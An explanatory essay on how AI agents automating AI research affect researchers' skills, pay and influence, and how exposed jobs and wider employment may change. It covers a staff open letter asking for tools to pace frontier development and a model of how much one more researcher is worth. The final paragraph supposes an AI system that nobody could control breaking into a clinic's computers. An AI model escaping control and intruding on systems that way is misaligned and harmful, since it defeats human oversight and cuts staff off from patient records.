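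Checking an agent's work requires skills that people usually learn by doing the work. Suppose an agent tells Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, that a new mix of training data has improved a model. She suspects that some test questions have leaked into the data, because she once made that mistake herself. Someone who has only supervised agents might not think of it. A senior Anthropic engineer quoted by OwnYourAI uses AI mainly "in cases where I know what the answer should be", and developed that ability by learning to program the hard way. The engineer thought people starting out now would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

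An experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) supports this worry. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly chose which ones could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code. The trial covered a single short session, so it can't show what years of such work would do.

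Junior staff may also be learning less from their colleagues. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Researchers presumably get answers sooner from agents. But a new engineer who never asks a senior colleague for help misses whatever else that colleague would have mentioned.

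Clark says Anthropic now expects to hire fewer people in some teams. It looks for early-career staff who grew up with language models, and it places more value on very experienced people, because the limit is increasingly the kinds of projects someone can imagine. Other staff are less comfortable with the change. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one as saying, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job".

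The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, four times the mid-August figure, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000, although running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price. Each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

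OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". In interviews, they said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

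### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff at several frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

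The signatories believe there is a real risk that automated research will advance AI faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but they haven't asked anyone to do so yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want governments involved because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

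Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count of signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are weak evidence of what the other employees think, since many of them don't work on frontier models and some may never have been asked to sign. Signing was also fairly safe, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The letter is better evidence of what the senior researchers who signed it think, since some of them would have to slow their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

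Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. In his view, engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is mild but thinks a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter's requests are so modest that people with very different views of the risk could sign it, so a signature doesn't show how large the signer thinks the risk is.

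### What one more researcher would be worth

Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion includes a formula for how much research a company gets from people and AI together:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is the number of human researchers, X is AI labour measured in human researchers, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. By this formula, one more person adds ((1−α) × R/L)^(1/σ) to research, as long as people do only the tasks that AI can't.

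Suppose Hanne's company has 100 human researchers and AI labour worth another 9,900, and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. The figures below are a calculation from his formula, not results that he reports:

| Tasks AI can do | Total research, relative to no AI | Value of one more researcher, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 68 | 23 |
| 97% | 97 | 6 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |

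At first, automation makes people more valuable. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the 100 researchers concentrate on the remaining 10%, which gets as much attention as if 1,000 people were spread over all the tasks. The automated tasks get as much attention as if 11,000 people were. Because the human tasks limit the pace of research, an extra person helps a great deal.

When AI can do 97% of the tasks, the same 100 people can concentrate on the remaining 3%, which then get as much attention as if about 3,300 researchers were spread across all the tasks. At 99%, the figure is 10,000, the same as for the automated tasks. People are then no longer a bottleneck, and adding a researcher helps no more than adding the same amount of AI labour.

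If the company had 100 times as much AI labour, the value of an extra researcher would collapse later than at 99% automation. One more person would be worth about 1,240 times as much as without AI when AI could do 99% of the tasks, and that value would fall back to its level without AI only at 99.99%. The fall could also be more sudden. If extra work on one task couldn't make up for a shortage on another at all, the value in the original example would climb to almost 100 times its level without AI, then drop straight back to that level. In an intelligence explosion, AI labour and the share of automated tasks would both be rising quickly, so Hanne might go from indispensable to replaceable in very little time.

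The formula also assumes that researchers are interchangeable and can move to whatever tasks are left. If the last human task is choosing research problems, someone who excels at fixing training code may lose value long before the average researcher does.

AI researchers' pay depends not only on the value of their research but also on what rival employers offer and how many other people could do the job. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star, and calls it naive to explain the gap only by some people being vastly better. If hundreds of good candidates want a position, the company can pay its usual salary even when an extra researcher is worth 23 times as much as before.

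After the collapse, pay could fall well below its old level, even though an extra researcher would still add as much research as before automation. If the company could buy the same amount of AI labour for $50 a day, it would have no reason to pay a person more than that for the research alone. It might still pay for other things, such as having somebody legally responsible for a decision.

Researchers who lost this value would also lose influence. In the example, if half of them resigned in protest when AI could do 90% of the tasks, the company would lose about 24% of its research. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, the loss would be about 1%. A company therefore has more reason to listen to a letter from its employees now than it would late in an intelligence explosion.

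### The heaviest users

AI use is very uneven, even among people with the same employer. At OpenAI in mid-August, researchers in the top tenth used more than ten times as much AI as the median researcher. OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) found that the heaviest 5% of users among its business customers sent about six times as many messages as the median user.

Heavy users also concentrate on a few activities. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor.

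*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026) describes a survey of 251 scientists, who estimated that AI let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts their estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are worse. METR's early 2025 trial partly supports this doubt, since the developers in it felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

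The best-known evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but a loss of skill within months would be worrying.

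Judgement is hard to measure. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those who trusted AI more on a task reported thinking less critically about the result, and those more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. This doesn't show that AI makes people less critical, since they may check less when a task is easy.

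Heavy use may also be tiring. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked to. This would probably be familiar to Dele, the owner of the scheduling-software business, whose agents work through the night and leave him reports to read and decisions to make every morning.

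There is the least evidence about the people who use AI most heavily. Most studies are about people who ask a chatbot questions, but more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Without a trial, it is hard to tell whether heavy use makes people productive or productive people become heavy users. A trial would have to take agents away from some of these users for months, and few would agree to take part.

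### How economists measure exposure

Economists usually measure exposure by listing the tasks in each job and judging whether AI could do them. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that a model alone could do this for about 15% of all tasks in the American economy. When they included software that could be built on top of the model, the figure rose to between 47% and 56%.

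The choice of what to count therefore matters more than small differences in the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues found that about 19% of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts about 42% of jobs above a similar threshold. A threshold also puts a job with 49% of its tasks exposed in a different category from one with 51%. Ratings also go out of date, since many describe the models of 2023.

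Other measures are based on what people use AI for. They avoid guesses about future software, but they can miss the people who lose work. Ruth, who writes product descriptions and newsletters for shops, never uses a chatbot. When a shopkeeper starts using one to write descriptions, the data show AI use in retail but not that a writer has lost a client.

Neither kind of measure shows which parts of a job would be left for people. An Anthropic analysis described in heise online's *AI Use* found that people mainly give AI their complex tasks, although it succeeds at only 66% of those, a lower rate than for simple tasks. In many jobs, handing over the complex tasks would leave people with the routine ones. Two jobs with equal exposure could change in opposite ways. If AI takes over the routine work, the job requires more skill and may pay better, but if it takes over the difficult work, more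 people can do what remains.

### Employment and pay in exposed jobs

The most discussed employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, but it had not fallen among older developers. Across all of the most exposed jobs, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly does the work instead of helping someone do it. Pay hardly changed.

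A rival explanation for the decline in entry-level software jobs is that technology companies needed to save money. They had hired far too many people during the pandemic, borrowing became much more expensive from 2022, and a change in American tax law raised the cost of software development the same year. Companies that want to save money often start by not hiring beginners. The timing fits this explanation quite well, because the decline started around the time ChatGPT came out, when AI could do much less of a developer's job than it can now.

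Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing workers within the same firm. If a firm cuts all hiring because of interest rates, the cut affects exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so it doesn't change the comparison. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies. But the method can't rule out a shock that specifically hit young people in exposed jobs, such as the end of a hiring boom for junior programmers.

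In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied data on about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised jobs for people to introduce it. From 2023, junior employment fell at these firms relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. The firms mostly hired fewer juniors instead of dismissing them. However, firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways that affect hiring.

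The evidence from Denmark is much less alarming. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time. The records end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

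These findings are compatible because young people are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in hiring among them barely changes averages for the whole workforce. People who are never hired don't appear in layoff figures, and they may not count as unemployed if they go back to university or take a different job. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory also found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

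Fewer young people are probably getting jobs as software developers, and AI may plausibly be part of the reason, but nobody has shown how large a part. Employment records from 2026 should help clarify this, because AI tools improved so much that year. The employment gap between younger and older developers should widen if AI is the main cause, including at firms with plenty of money, but narrow if the main cause was interest rates and earlier overhiring, as those effects fade.

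For freelancers like Ruth, the effects showed up sooner. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2023) found that after ChatGPT came out, freelancers on an online marketplace who worked in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. A good record on the site didn't protect them. Freelancers have no contract that requires clients to keep hiring them, so their earnings can fall within months.

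### Who would gain from faster or slower change

Whether AI benefits its owners or its customers depends largely on competition. Suppose a shop pays Ruth $40 for a product description, and a model can write one for 10 cents' worth of computing. Ruth loses the work whether one company sells such a model or several do. If several companies sell equally good models, the price falls towards 10 cents. The shop keeps the saving, or passes it on to shoppers if other shops are doing the same. If only one company has a good enough model, it can charge nearly $40 and keep nearly all the saving.

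If a fast explosion spread to the rest of the economy, all three would lose much of what they now earn from their work. Hanne's research would become more valuable and then lose its value, perhaps within a year. But she probably owns shares in her employer, and these could rise as her work became less useful. Dele would have better agents, but so would his customers, and a clinic that could have an agent write its scheduling software wouldn't need to buy his. Ruth would lose her work first and then have to compete for other jobs with everyone who lost theirs later.

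The gains would go mainly to the owners of chips, models, power stations and land. Anthropic's stock market listing in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*) lets the public own part of a frontier company. But most people own few shares or none, so without new taxes or public ownership they would benefit mainly through lower prices. Even prices might not fall if the leading company kept its best systems to itself.

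In a bounded speedup, AI research might go two or three times as fast and then stop accelerating, and some of the work would still need people. This could be the best outcome for Hanne, because her company could stay for years in the range where one more researcher is very valuable. It would also suit Dele, who could do the work of a much larger firm while his knowledge of how clinics operate remained scarce. Rival models would stay close enough in ability to keep prices down, so customers would receive much of the gain. Ruth would still lose most of her writing work, but she would have more time to find something else, and more employers would still need people.

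If adoption were slow, even extremely capable AI might change most jobs only gradually. Dele would keep his advantage for longer because his competitors would be slow to copy him. Ruth might keep the clients who like dealing with her, although there could still be few openings for beginners. Hanne would have more to fear from investors than from automation. If customers didn't pay enough to cover the cost of data centres, she could lose her job and much of her savings at the same time. Early adopters and the companies that had already sold the chips would gain the most.

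A nurse at one of Dele's clinics is among the least exposed, because AI can do little of her work without a capable robot. In a bounded speedup she would probably do well. Software and advice would get cheaper, people would spend more of their money on things that remain scarce, such as nursing, and her pay could rise.

A fast explosion would be riskier for her. Many people who had lost office jobs might retrain as nurses, and patients without an income would have less to spend on care. Robots might eventually take over the physical work too, though building them, testing them and selling them to hospitals would take years. Low exposure also wouldn't protect her from the dangers that worried the letter's signatories. If an AI system that nobody could control broke into the clinic's computers, she would lose access to her patients' records even if AI could do little of her own work.
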